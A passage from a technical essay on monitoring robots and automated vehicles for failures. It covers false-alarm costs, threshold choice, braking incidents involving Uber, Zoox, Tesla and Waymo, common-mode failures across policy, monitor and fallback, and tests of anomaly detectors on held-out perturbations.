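Balanced accuracy was 0.78 for both settings, but it gives failing and successful runs equal weight, so it doesn't show how many alarms are false when failures are rare. If 1% of runs fail and the monitor catches 92% of them, it must interrupt fewer than 1% of successful runs for at least half of its alarms to be correct.

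Many of FIPER's test runs used deliberately altered conditions, which can raise the scores of successful runs too. In a familiar workplace, the false-alarm rate might be much lower. If it were 5%, the 1,000 runs would produce about 50 false alarms, and 16% of all alarms would be true. But the rate also depends on the task. When the robot had to push a T-shaped object, FIPER raised false alarms in 56% of successful runs.

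A walking robot operates continuously rather than in separate runs, and its monitor may make 50 decisions a second, or 180,000 an hour. If each decision has a 0.01% chance of being a false alarm, the monitor averages 18 false alarms an hour. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in an hour below 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 18 million decisions, assuming the decisions are independent. In practice false alarms cluster, so two stumbles might account for all 18. Engineers therefore learn more from counting alarms over many hours of normal operation than from a false-alarm rate per decision. Even 100 hours without a false alarm would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about three per 100 hours.

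### What an unnecessary stop does

At one minute per run, the arm's 1,000 runs take just under 17 hours. If a person needs two minutes to clear each alarm, clearing the 347 false ones takes almost 12 hours. Repeated hard stops also strain gears and brakes, and could eventually cause the kind of fault the monitor is meant to detect.

When fewer than 3% of alarms are true, an operator who dismisses every alarm is right more than 97% of the time and may stop checking them. If a monitor detects 92% of failures but the operator acts on only half of the alarms, the operator responds to about 46% of failures.

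A sudden stop can also injure someone. In April 2024, two motorcyclists each ran into the back of a test vehicle belonging to the robotaxi company Zoox. According to Zoox, one vehicle had braked too hard for a cyclist alongside it, and the other had wrongly predicted a collision. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated and concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox argued that the risk was low, but it had already changed the software and later filed a recall.

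NHTSA investigated Tesla for longer over much milder braking. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 cars and 1,182 complaints to the agency. The complaints typically described a drop of 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed. Drivers saw nothing ahead to explain the braking, and they usually overrode it with the accelerator. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, but noted that it had not ruled out a defect. A false alarm is less dangerous when a driver can override the car, and most robots have no such person on board.

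Drivers have also reported unwarranted emergency braking in Hondas. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that NHTSA was investigating around 3 million vehicles, and that 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents may be linked to the problem. According to NHTSA, many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. These figures leave out the crashes the system prevented, so they can't be used to judge whether it does more harm than good.

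### Braking held back to avoid false alarms

Such incidents push engineers to make automatic responses rarer or slower. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB, its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software treated her as a new object each time the label changed, so it lost track of her earlier path.

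The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber's engineers had added "action suppression", which delayed planned braking for one second so that false alarms would not cause extreme manoeuvres. The design also ruled out emergency braking when it could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, Uber told investigators that it had disabled emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

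The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h), or 17.4 m/s. A rough calculation assumes that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the car at 7 m/s². If a car at that speed starts an emergency stop when it is 1.2 seconds away from the pedestrian, it hits at about 17 mph. If it waits one second first, it still hits at 39 mph.

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to act instead. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test vehicles, and the NTSB criticized this for reducing the safety margin. The developers of Auto GCAS also prioritized avoiding false alarms, but they kept an automatic recovery as the last step, while Uber suppressed the automatic response and left the emergency to a much less reliable fallback.

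### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Engineers can choose a threshold by comparing the cost of a missed failure with that of an unnecessary stop. Let *M* be the extra loss when the monitor misses a failure it could have caught, and *S* the cost of stopping a run that would have succeeded. The average cost per run is

*J* = *πM*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *π*)*Sf*

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as

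(increase in *d*) / (increase in *f*) > (1 − *π*)*S* / *πM*

The table applies this rule to FIPER's two settings, with 10 failures in 1,000 runs. It gives the total cost in units of one unnecessary stop. The last column shows the total if the team cancels every run.

| Cost of a miss, in stops | No monitor | Catches 72%, interrupts 16% | Catches 92%, interrupts 35% | Cancel every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
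| 20 | 200 | 214 | 363 | 990 |
| 50 | 500 | 298 | 387 | 990 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 1,558 | 747 | 990 |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 14,158 | 4,347 | 990 |

For a fenced-off warehouse arm that occasionally drops a cardboard box, a miss might be 20 times as bad as a stop, and running the arm without the monitor would be slightly better than using either setting. If the boxes contain glass and the ratio is 50, the less sensitive setting is best. For a robot near people, the more sensitive setting is best at a ratio of 500, although it interrupts a third of good runs. At 5,000, the best option is to cancel every run, so the robot shouldn't do this job until its policy or its monitor improves.

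The failure rate matters as much as the costs. If a new batch of crushed boxes makes 10% of the warehouse arm's runs fail, the more sensitive setting becomes the cheapest even at a cost ratio of 20. A threshold chosen for normal conditions may be too high once conditions change, which is when the monitor is most useful.

Stopping can itself be dangerous, so a robot near people doesn't always need a lower threshold. If one stop in 20 makes a humanoid fall and do as much harm as a missed failure, the average stop is at least a twentieth as bad as a miss. A miss is then at most 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and neither setting is worth using at a 1% failure rate. A weak fallback has a similar effect, because catching a failure helps little if the robot fails anyway. For unanticipated failures, engineers have to guess both the failure rate and how bad a miss would be, so the rule can only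 show which assumptions would justify a threshold.

### When safe and unsafe states look alike

No threshold can separate two situations that the monitor represents in the same way. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) examines this problem in filters that evaluate actions from a world model's latent state. If that compressed state omits an obstacle, the filter can't distinguish a move that hits the obstacle from the same move with a clear path, so to block the unsafe move it must also block the safe one.

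To measure the effect, the researchers group recorded moves into cells with similar latent states and actions. If a cell contains 30 safe moves and one unsafe move, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to reject all 31 to block the unsafe one. They define the overlap as the share of safe moves whose cell also contains an unsafe move. They prove that this is the smallest share of safe moves such a filter can reject while blocking every recorded unsafe move.

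One experiment compared three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block appears in a random place. The camera shows the block, but the ball's position and speed don't reveal it. The first filter used the planner's own latent state, and the second used the latent state of a world model trained partly to predict danger. The third used a separate image encoder trained only on examples labelled safe or unsafe. The overlap was 96–97% for the first, 94–96% for the second and 44–46% for the third, although these figures depend on the number of cells.

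Practical filters don't have to make one decision per cell, so Mootz and colleagues also trained a classifier for each design. They used conformal prediction on recorded unsafe moves to set each classifier's threshold, to limit how many unsafe moves it accepts. The table shows the share of safe moves each filter refused.

| Target share of unsafe moves accepted | Planner's latent state | Trained partly on danger | Separate encoder |
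|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 64% | 28% |
| 1% | 40% | 43% | 21% |
| 2% | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

With a 2% target, the planner reached 39% of reachable goals with the first filter, 32% with the second and 72% with the third. It also reached 72% without a filter, but 48% of all runs without a filter ended in a collision with a wall or the block, compared with 7% under the third filter. Collisions were even rarer under the first two filters, mainly because those filters often stopped the ball permanently.

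The first filter accepted about 2% of all unsafe moves, in line with the target, but 15% of those that were unsafe only because of the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, it refused both the safe and the unsafe move in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116. The separate encoder's filter accepted the safe move and refused the unsafe one in 86% of pairs.

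These results come from one simulated maze and one world model. They suggest that a better representation can reduce false alarms without allowing more misses, which changing the threshold cannot do. But the separate encoder used labelled collisions to learn which details to keep, so it could discard a detail that matters only for a kind of danger missing from those labels.

### Cheaper responses and second signals

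Engineers can also make each false alarm less disruptive. A robot can slow down at a low threshold and stop only at a higher one. Halving a vehicle's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter, so slowing down gives the monitor more time to gather evidence. If slowing down is a tenth as bad as stopping and prevents failures equally often, FIPER's less sensitive setting is worth using once a missed failure is about 2.2 times as bad as a stop, instead of 22 times. The two responses won't prevent failures equally often when a humanoid is already toppling.

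Another option is to act only if a second signal confirms the alarm. Two independent monitors, each with a detection rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 35%, would both flag about 85% of failing runs and 12% of successful ones. At a failure rate of 1%, only 6.5% of the confirmed alarms would be true. Five such monitors would have to agree before more than half of the confirmed alarms were true, and that rule would catch only 66% of failures. Real monitors usually share sensors or training data, so they tend to raise false alarms on the same runs, and confirmation helps less. Different kinds of sensors may be more independent. NHTSA noted that some of Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021.

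Waiting to confirm an alarm delays the response, as it did in the Uber car. A car can instead brake gently while it checks. Braking at 3 m/s² during a one-second check slows the car by almost 7 mph, and a false alarm causes little more than a brief slowdown.

### Remote help in the San Francisco power cut

A robot can also stop and ask a person for help, in which case a false alarm causes only a short delay as long as someone answers quickly. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests for confirmation created a backlog.

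Waymo (2026) reported to California's transport regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had few problems in the first hours. Requests far exceeded their usual volume from about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and drove on by themselves after over 96% of them. That percentage is not a false-alarm rate, because the count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and some vehicles may have needed the answer they were waiting for.

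Many of the stops caused problems whether or not they were necessary. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. It also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 vehicles were in the area. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so remote workers may have had to free them in a particular order.

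The backlog arose because one event made many vehicles ask for help at once. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute. If 830 vehicles each send one request an hour, about 14 arrive every minute and the workers keep up. If the rate triples, about 42 arrive every minute and the queue at first grows by 22 a minute. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per vehicle. Missy Cummings, a researcher at George Mason University, argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

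Waymo has since changed its software so that staff can mark an area as blacked out, which lets vehicles cross dark junctions with fewer requests. The cost rule favors fewer stops when a stopped car may block an ambulance, but crossing a dark junction is also riskier than crossing one with working lights, so the best threshold could move either way. Someone has to recognize a blackout before the area can be marked. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. An alert for a surge in requests of any kind could warn staff about a problem nobody had anticipated, but they would still need a safe way to deal with hundreds of waiting vehicles.

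## Whether policy, monitor and fallback fail together

The San Francisco power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote workers because it affected hundreds of vehicles at once. A single robot has a similar weakness if one cause can make its policy, monitor and fallback all fail. The failure of supposedly separate safeguards from a shared cause is called a common-mode failure.

Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides on reliability, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the shared cause into a root cause, which is what goes wrong, and a coupling factor, which is the property that exposes several parts to it. If two pressure sensors share one opening in a pipe and dirt plugs it, the dirt is the root cause and the shared opening is the coupling factor. For a robot, the coupling factor may be the simulator in which engineers trained the policy, monitor and fallback.

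### An overheated knee

Suppose the simulator lets a quadruped's knee motor produce up to 40 newton-metres no matter how long the robot has been running. A real motor heats up, and after ten minutes of running uphill, its electronics limit it to 30 newton-metres to prevent damage. Running needs at most 28, so the policy keeps the robot moving exactly as before, and a monitor that compares predicted with measured motion detects nothing unusual.

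Then the robot trips on a root and needs 36 newton-metres of torque at the knee to catch itself. A fall predictor trained in the simulator has learned that the robot recovers from stumbles of this size, so it raises no alarm until the leg has folded much further than usual. The recovery controller then commands the 36 newton-metres that worked in training, but the knee delivers only 30 and the robot falls. The simulator's missing torque limit let the policy run too fast for a hot motor, delayed the alarm and taught the recovery controller a movement that the leg couldn't perform.

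Omissions from the simulator are easier to catch when they change ordinary motion. Soft ground alters every step, so a dynamics model trained in a simulator without it will usually predict those steps badly. But no simulator is exact, and the model also makes errors when a healthy robot walks on a laboratory floor. Engineers have to raise the alarm threshold until those errors no longer trigger it, and the error caused by a mild effect, such as the drag of a light cable, may then stay below the threshold. Not every omission causes a failure. The A1 crossed sand and mud even though its simulator had no sinking ground.

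### What the parts can share

| Shared part | How it can mislead several safeguards | A check that doesn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | It leaves the same effect out of all their training | Recordings from the real robot |
| State estimator | A wrong height or speed reaches all of them | Raw joint and tilt readings |
| Sensor | One faulty reading hides a real change or imitates one | A sensor that measures something else |
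| Image encoder | It discards a detail before the policy or the monitor can use it | A separately trained encoder |
| Calibration set | The same unrepresentative runs set every threshold | Runs from other places and seasons |

An error in the simulator affects every robot trained in it, while a broken sensor affects one robot from the moment it breaks. Each of the 737 MAX crashes began with a single faulty sensor. On ANYmal, a drifting height estimate made the selector start the walking network while the robot was lying down. Engineers sometimes share a part on purpose. FIPER, for example, uses the policy's image encoder.

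A shared calibration set is harder to notice, because holding some runs back from training looks like an independent check. Seo and colleagues set UNISafe's uncertainty threshold using runs that its world model had not trained on, but those runs came from the same dataset. The threshold therefore limits how often the filter rejects familiar transitions, but it can't correct for a gap in the whole dataset.

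### The effect on failure rates

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975 to estimate the effect of shared causes. If two parts each fail with probability *p*, and a share *β* of each part's failures comes from a shared cause, then

P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − *β*)*p*]² + *βp*

Suppose a monitor and a fallback each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If 30% of each one's failures have a shared cause, both fail about 3.5% of the time (0.07² + 0.03). Adding a third safeguard with the same failure rate would reduce the chance that all of them fail from 1% to 0.1% in the independent case, but only from 3.5% to 3.0% in the shared-cause case. This calculation treats a shared cause as disabling every safeguard, so it is too pessimistic if one of them can keep working.

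The chance that both fail matters most when either part could save the robot alone, for example if the alarm summons a person and a separate tilt sensor starts the fallback. If the fallback has to wait for the alarm, a failure of either one prevents the rescue. The rescue then fails 19% of the time with independent failures and 16.5% of the time with the shared cause. The rate is lower with the shared cause because more of the failures coincide.

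A shared cause of failure does far more harm when it affects the policy as well as the monitor and fallback. Suppose the policy fails in 10% of runs, and the rescue (the monitor and fallback together) would fail in 10% of runs if the robot needed it. If 30% of these failures are shared and the rest are independent, the policy and the rescue both fail in 3.5% of runs. The rescue then fails in 35% of the runs where the robot needs it, although a test on randomly chosen runs would have given a rate of 10%.

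The 30% is only an illustration. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives a *β* of 0.5% to 5% for control logic and 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices they trigger. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, gives 30% to a system with the worst grade on every item, including separation and similarity. Both rely on expert judgement about industrial equipment. Three networks trained in one simulator would get poor grades for separation and similarity, but the checklists can't show what their *β* would be.

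### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers once hoped to make failures independent by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

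Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one programmer checked for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180° also gives a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The shared faults involved versions from both universities, so working 3,000 miles apart did not make the programmers' mistakes independent.

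Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent the method, and some of his former students disputed the result. They objected to the classroom programmers, the small problem and the lack of strict development rules. They also cited a UCLA project that had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed from six programs before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a vote fails when versions fail on the same input, which quite different faults can cause. They found no evidence that the UCLA project had tested for such shared failures. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by methods close to UCLA's, did test for them and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

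Knight and Leveson make the better case on independence, but their data also show that voting helped. A single version failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, and a vote among three failed about 40 times. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about once. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes reporting how much of the expected improvement voting achieves. A similar calculation from these rates gives 94%, which makes the result look excellent even though the vote failed about 40 times as often as expected under independence.

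Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The 48 accepted programs came from different models and used three programming languages. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A simulator influences a robot's safeguards in a similar way, because they all learn its physics.

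### Correlated errors between networks

Separately trained neural networks also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them with different architectures. Improving two networks may therefore make each fail less often but make their remaining failures more likely to coincide.

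When errors are correlated, a vote can be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting could not reveal which one.

Using models from different suppliers may not do much to prevent shared failures. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors on numerical estimates had an average correlation of 0.83 between pairs of models, or 0.64 to 0.67 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were not detectably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models. Kim and colleagues did find a higher correlation between models from the same company, but sharing a company explained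 only part of the agreement.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, describe the limit for vision systems. Suppose two detectors process an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Combining their results can find at most two of the three objects, because no vote can recover an object that every detector missed. Nagao and Machida propose measuring this limit before choosing a voting rule, and apply the measure to different detectors and cameras in a driving simulator.

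These comparisons are between networks doing the same task, and most involve language models. A robot's monitor has a different and sometimes easier task than its policy, since it can detect a wrong action without computing the right one. But a policy and a monitor trained in the same simulator may share more of their training data than two companies' language models do.

The evidence from robots is indirect. For example, UNISafe's networks agreed on a wrong prediction, and VFD missed failures on a familiar task. None of the robot experiments described so far compares a monitor trained in the policy's simulator with one trained elsewhere, so none of them gives a value for *β*.

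### Stable walking that existed only in a model

*Beyond Domain Randomization* shows how a learned dynamics model can predict that a failing policy will work. The researchers trained a walking policy and a dynamics model together in one randomized simulator for TRON 1, a 19 kg two-legged robot. In one test, they trained a dynamics model only on data from one fully trained policy. The model predicted that a different policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately in the simulator. The training data hardly covered the states that the second policy reached.

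The developers checked this prediction against the simulator, so the error did not come from a difference between simulation and reality. A safety filter based on such a model could approve actions that lead to a fall, and a fallback trained inside it could learn steps that don't work. A residual monitor would detect the error once the robot's motion departed from the prediction, but by then the robot might already be falling.

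More varied data greatly reduced the problem. The developers always used 40,000 steps of data but varied the number of policies it came from. After further training inside the resulting models, the walking policies earned a normalized reward of 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with data from 50 and 0.90 with data from 320.

The developers also penalized the policy for entering states where the model was uncertain. On slippery ground in simulation, a moderate penalty raised the success rate from 77.6% to 93.6%, while a penalty ten times as large lowered it to 60.4%. They measured uncertainty as disagreement among several output networks, which all used features from one shared network. If the shared network represented a situation wrongly, the output networks could still agree.

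### Ways to separate the safeguards

The simplest remedy is to set the monitor's threshold using real runs, where engineers can see how large ordinary prediction errors are. But this doesn't help with the hot knee motor, which produces the same motion as a cold one until the robot stumbles.

Retraining on real data can do more. For TRON 1, the data were about 30 minutes of recorded motion with a 15 kg load and another 30 minutes on oiled plastic. With the load, the model's typical error in forward speed fell from 0.49 to 0.11 m/s. The original policy failed all five trials in each condition, while the retrained policies succeeded in four of five with the load and all five on the oil. But both conditions were chosen in advance, and developers can't record data for a condition they haven't anticipated.

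A monitor can instead use an analytic model, which is a set of equations written by engineers. This model isn't learned from data, so it has no training gaps, but it may omit the same effects as the simulator because simulators use similar equations. For example, equations for rigid legs don't include heat unless someone adds it.

Fitting the equations to real measurements can also go wrong. In a test from the same study, the researchers estimated friction by replaying recorded motion in a simulator. They got a coefficient of 0.89, when the true value was 0.25. A policy trained with the estimate failed throughout the test. A monitor that used it would calculate that a foot pressing down with 40 newtons could push sideways with about 36 newtons without slipping, when it would slip at 10.

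Giving the monitor different sensors from the policy's can separate the two more completely. A temperature sensor in the knee would detect overheating before the robot stumbled, without a model of the robot's motion. A sensor that measures a new quantity usually adds more than a second sensor of the same kind, since two cameras from different manufacturers can both fail in fog. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diverse equipment because it is more complex and may lead to maintenance errors. Designers also have to anticipate overheating before they would add a temperature sensor.

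Engineers can make a fallback less dependent on the simulator by designing it to need less from the robot. If the recovery controller never uses more than 24 newton-metres, the hot knee can still deliver that torque, and so can a knee weakened to the same degree by a low battery or a worn part. The engineers don't have to predict which of these will occur. But the robot can then no longer recover from a stumble that takes 36 newton-metres, even with a cold motor. Letting the joints yield under damping requires even less, but leaves the robot on the ground. A hand-written controller can also depend on the simulator. The model-based recovery controller that Yang and colleagues used on the A1 was not a neural network, but they had tuned it in simulation.

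Tests in a second simulator can reveal a policy that exploits the way the first one calculates contact. The TRON 1 team trained its policies in Isaac Sim and tested them in MuJoCo, with a heavy load and on slippery ground. But engineers enter the motor limits in both simulators, and if they give the knee a constant 40 newton-metres in each, the quadruped will recover in both. Disagreement between simulators is therefore more informative than agreement. In the 1980s, some engineers proposed testing software by accepting any output on which two versions agreed. Knight and Leveson warned that this could miss errors common to both versions.

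Engineers could also easily measure how often the safeguards fail together in a second simulator. They could add a torque limit that tightens as the motor heats up, leave the policy, monitor and fallback unchanged, and record which of the three fail in each run. It would take about 250 runs to distinguish a joint failure rate of 3.5% from the 1% expected if the failures were independent. The result would apply only to the effect they added.

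## Whether tests on held-out perturbations predict unanticipated failures

Adding a motor's heat limit to a simulator tests the safeguards against a fault that somebody has already thought of. Researchers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has anticipated, so they use known faults as substitutes. They withhold a perturbation family (a group of test disturbances of one kind, such as changed friction or delayed sensors) while developing the monitor, then check whether the finished monitor detects it.

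### How to withhold a family

Suppose a team has nine perturbation families for its quadruped. It sets delayed sensors aside and uses the other eight for every decision about the monitor, including which signals it reads, how many steps it averages over and what threshold it uses. The team then freezes the monitor and tests it on delayed sensors. It repeats the whole process, withholding each of the other eight families in turn. It should report all nine results separately, because an average can hide a family that the monitor misses completely.

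Keeping a perturbation family out of training isn't enough if it influences other decisions about the monitor. FIPER chose its window length and threshold type from results on the tasks it reported, and Xu and colleagues picked the best score for each setting afterwards. Such choices can make a lucky result look like success. If each of ten window lengths has an independent 20% chance of catching the withheld family by luck, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. Adjusting a monitor after a poor result and then repeating the test creates the same problem.

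Information about the held-out perturbations can also influence a monitor's design without any test data. An oily floor is not much of a new condition for a monitor that engineers tuned on ice, because both reduce friction. Developers who know that the test includes delayed sensors may add a check on time stamps, which they would not have added for a failure they did not anticipate. A second team could prevent this by choosing the held-out families of perturbations in secret.

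Classifiers trained on recorded failures were tested on held-out tasks, but not on held-out kinds of failure. Testing monitors trained only on successful runs comes closer to showing whether they can detect unanticipated failures, but the people who chose the monitors' settings may already have seen the failures used in the test.

### What nine out of nine would show

Suppose the monitor catches all nine families and nothing leaked. If it would miss a share *m* of all families, its chance of catching nine randomly chosen ones is

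P(nine caught) = (1 − *m*)⁹

This chance is 5% when *m* is about 28%, so a perfect result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a monitor that misses more than a quarter of families. Lowering the upper limit on *m* to 10% would take 29 families without a miss, and lowering it to 5% would take 59. Running each family a thousand times makes the nine individual detection rates more precise but doesn't lower this limit, which depends on the number of families.

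Even the 28% figure depends on future failures resembling random draws from the pool of tested families, and the calculation sets no limit for failures outside that pool. Designers include families they can imagine, and usually ones they can simulate easily. Simulated faults tend to occur one at a time and begin at a definite moment. The Qantas 72 upset required two false spikes 1.2 seconds apart, a combination that years of reviews and simulations had missed.

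### Nine anomalies on a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* tests eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander with an eight-number state and four possible engine commands. It fits every detector to 30 normal runs and sets its threshold on normal data alone. It then introduces each anomaly at step 166 of 500 in 20 runs and compares each of these runs with a normal one at the same time steps.

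The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each anomaly. The fourth column shows the share of normal moments that detector would flag if its threshold were set to catch 95% of faulty ones. The last column uses the detector's actual threshold and counts a run without an alarm as 334 steps, the time left after the fault begins.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Steps to alarm |
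|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Statistics of recent readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout | Statistics of recent readings | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Statistics of recent readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density of states | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Scaled movements | Ensemble dynamics | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Stuck actuator | Density of states | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
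| Gradually scaled movements | Ensemble dynamics | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed observations | Ensemble dynamics | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Scaled movements after one command only | Ensemble dynamics | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

A team that had tested only corrupted sensors would have expected nearly perfect detection, but delays were detected much less reliably. A delayed reading is a real reading that arrives late, so it doesn't look unusual by itself. The last anomaly changes the lander's movement only when the policy fires the main engine, so most steps are normal.

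Picking the best detector for each anomaly after seeing the results is one of the leaks described above, but the published averages suggest its effect is small here. Choosing the detector with the highest average AUROC on eight anomalies and testing it on the ninth would have selected the ensemble dynamics detector all nine times. Its average AUROC is 0.874, compared with 0.893 for the detectors picked after seeing the results.

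The larger problem is the threshold. The ensemble detector's alarm threshold was its highest score on normal validation data. The detector took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm and never raised one for the anomaly tied to a single command. The detector based on recent readings took 49 steps on average, but its AUROC was 0.533 for delayed observations and 0.489 for the single-command anomaly. These scores are so close to chance that its alarms in those runs were probably not responses to the fault.

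Detection also depends on the severity of the perturbation within a single family. When the developers made the lander's movements 15% larger, the ensemble detector's AUROC was 0.61, and it reached 0.93 only when they more than doubled the size of the movements. Results that vary this much within one family are a weak basis for predicting how well the detector will work on another.

### Noise that earlier tests had left out

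The ensemble dynamics detector has since faced a family that was missing from the tests its developers used. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, observed that benchmarks usually added independent noise at each step or made a constant change, such as altered gravity. A smudge on a camera lens instead causes similar errors in one image after another. To imitate this, they made each error depend on an earlier one:

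error(*t*) = *φ* × error(*t* − 1) + new noise

With *φ* at 0.95, as in their illustration, each error is close to the previous one. They trained policies with independent noise, then switched to correlated noise of the same overall size partway through a run.

A detector that predicts one step ahead can easily miss this change. Suppose a height sensor is typically off by 1 cm. Two successive errors typically differ by 1.4 cm if they are independent, but by only about 0.3 cm if their correlation is 0.95. A model that treats each reading as the true height would therefore predict the next reading more accurately after the fault than before, and an alarm triggered by large prediction errors would not go off.

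The ensemble detector's success on standard anomalies did not carry over to correlated noise. Its AUROC averaged 0.93 on five severe standard anomalies in each of two simulated tasks. On correlated noise, it averaged 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the state itself. Two statistical methods for detecting changes in a data stream did little better overall and were close to chance on a simulated arm.

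However, Nasvytis and colleagues chose correlated noise because they predicted, from the way these detectors work, that it would defeat them, and they were also introducing a competing detector. Real surprises aren't chosen to exploit a detector's weakness. The study's noise levels reflect how much independent noise lowers a policy's reward, so they don't show how much harm the correlation itself did.

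DEXTER, the competing detector, computes hundreds of statistics over the last ten readings and scores them with isolation forests, which measure how few random splits separate a data point from the rest. Its AUROC averaged 0.83 with noisy observations and 0.70 with a noisy state. But it averaged only 0.65 on the severe standard anomalies, far below the ensemble detector. The two detectors did well on different families of anomalies, and the researchers suggest combining them.

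### Whether different faults leave similar traces

If most faults affected a robot's readings in a few similar ways, a monitor that caught the tested families would probably catch new ones as well. DEEDEE, the simple detector that Aljaafari and colleagues developed, offers some support for this. It replaces DEXTER's 794 statistics for each sensor with two, the average of the last ten readings and the similarity of the newest reading to the other nine:

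similarity = 1.5 × exp(−Σ(*x*ₙₑw − *x*ᵢ)²/*σ*²)

The average changes when readings settle at a new level, and the similarity changes when they fluctuate differently. Neither statistic directly measures correlation over time, but DEEDEE's AUROC averaged 0.82 on 24 tests with correlated noise, compared with 0.75 for DEXTER and 0.60 for the ensemble detector. Aljaafari and colleagues take this as a hint that different anomalies have similar effects.

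This is the best argument for trusting held-out tests, but the same paper contains evidence against it. When a simulated reaching arm was subjected to severe changes in its motor commands or a constant outside force, DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72, while the ensemble detector scored at least 0.95. These faults were apparently easier to detect in the relation between command and movement than in the two statistics. The researchers also tuned *σ* on 100 runs, and if those runs contained the anomalies used in the test, the test was not held out. They also ask whether DEEDEE can distinguish kinds of noise or only detects that noise has appeared.

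### Twenty kinds of failure in a surgical robot

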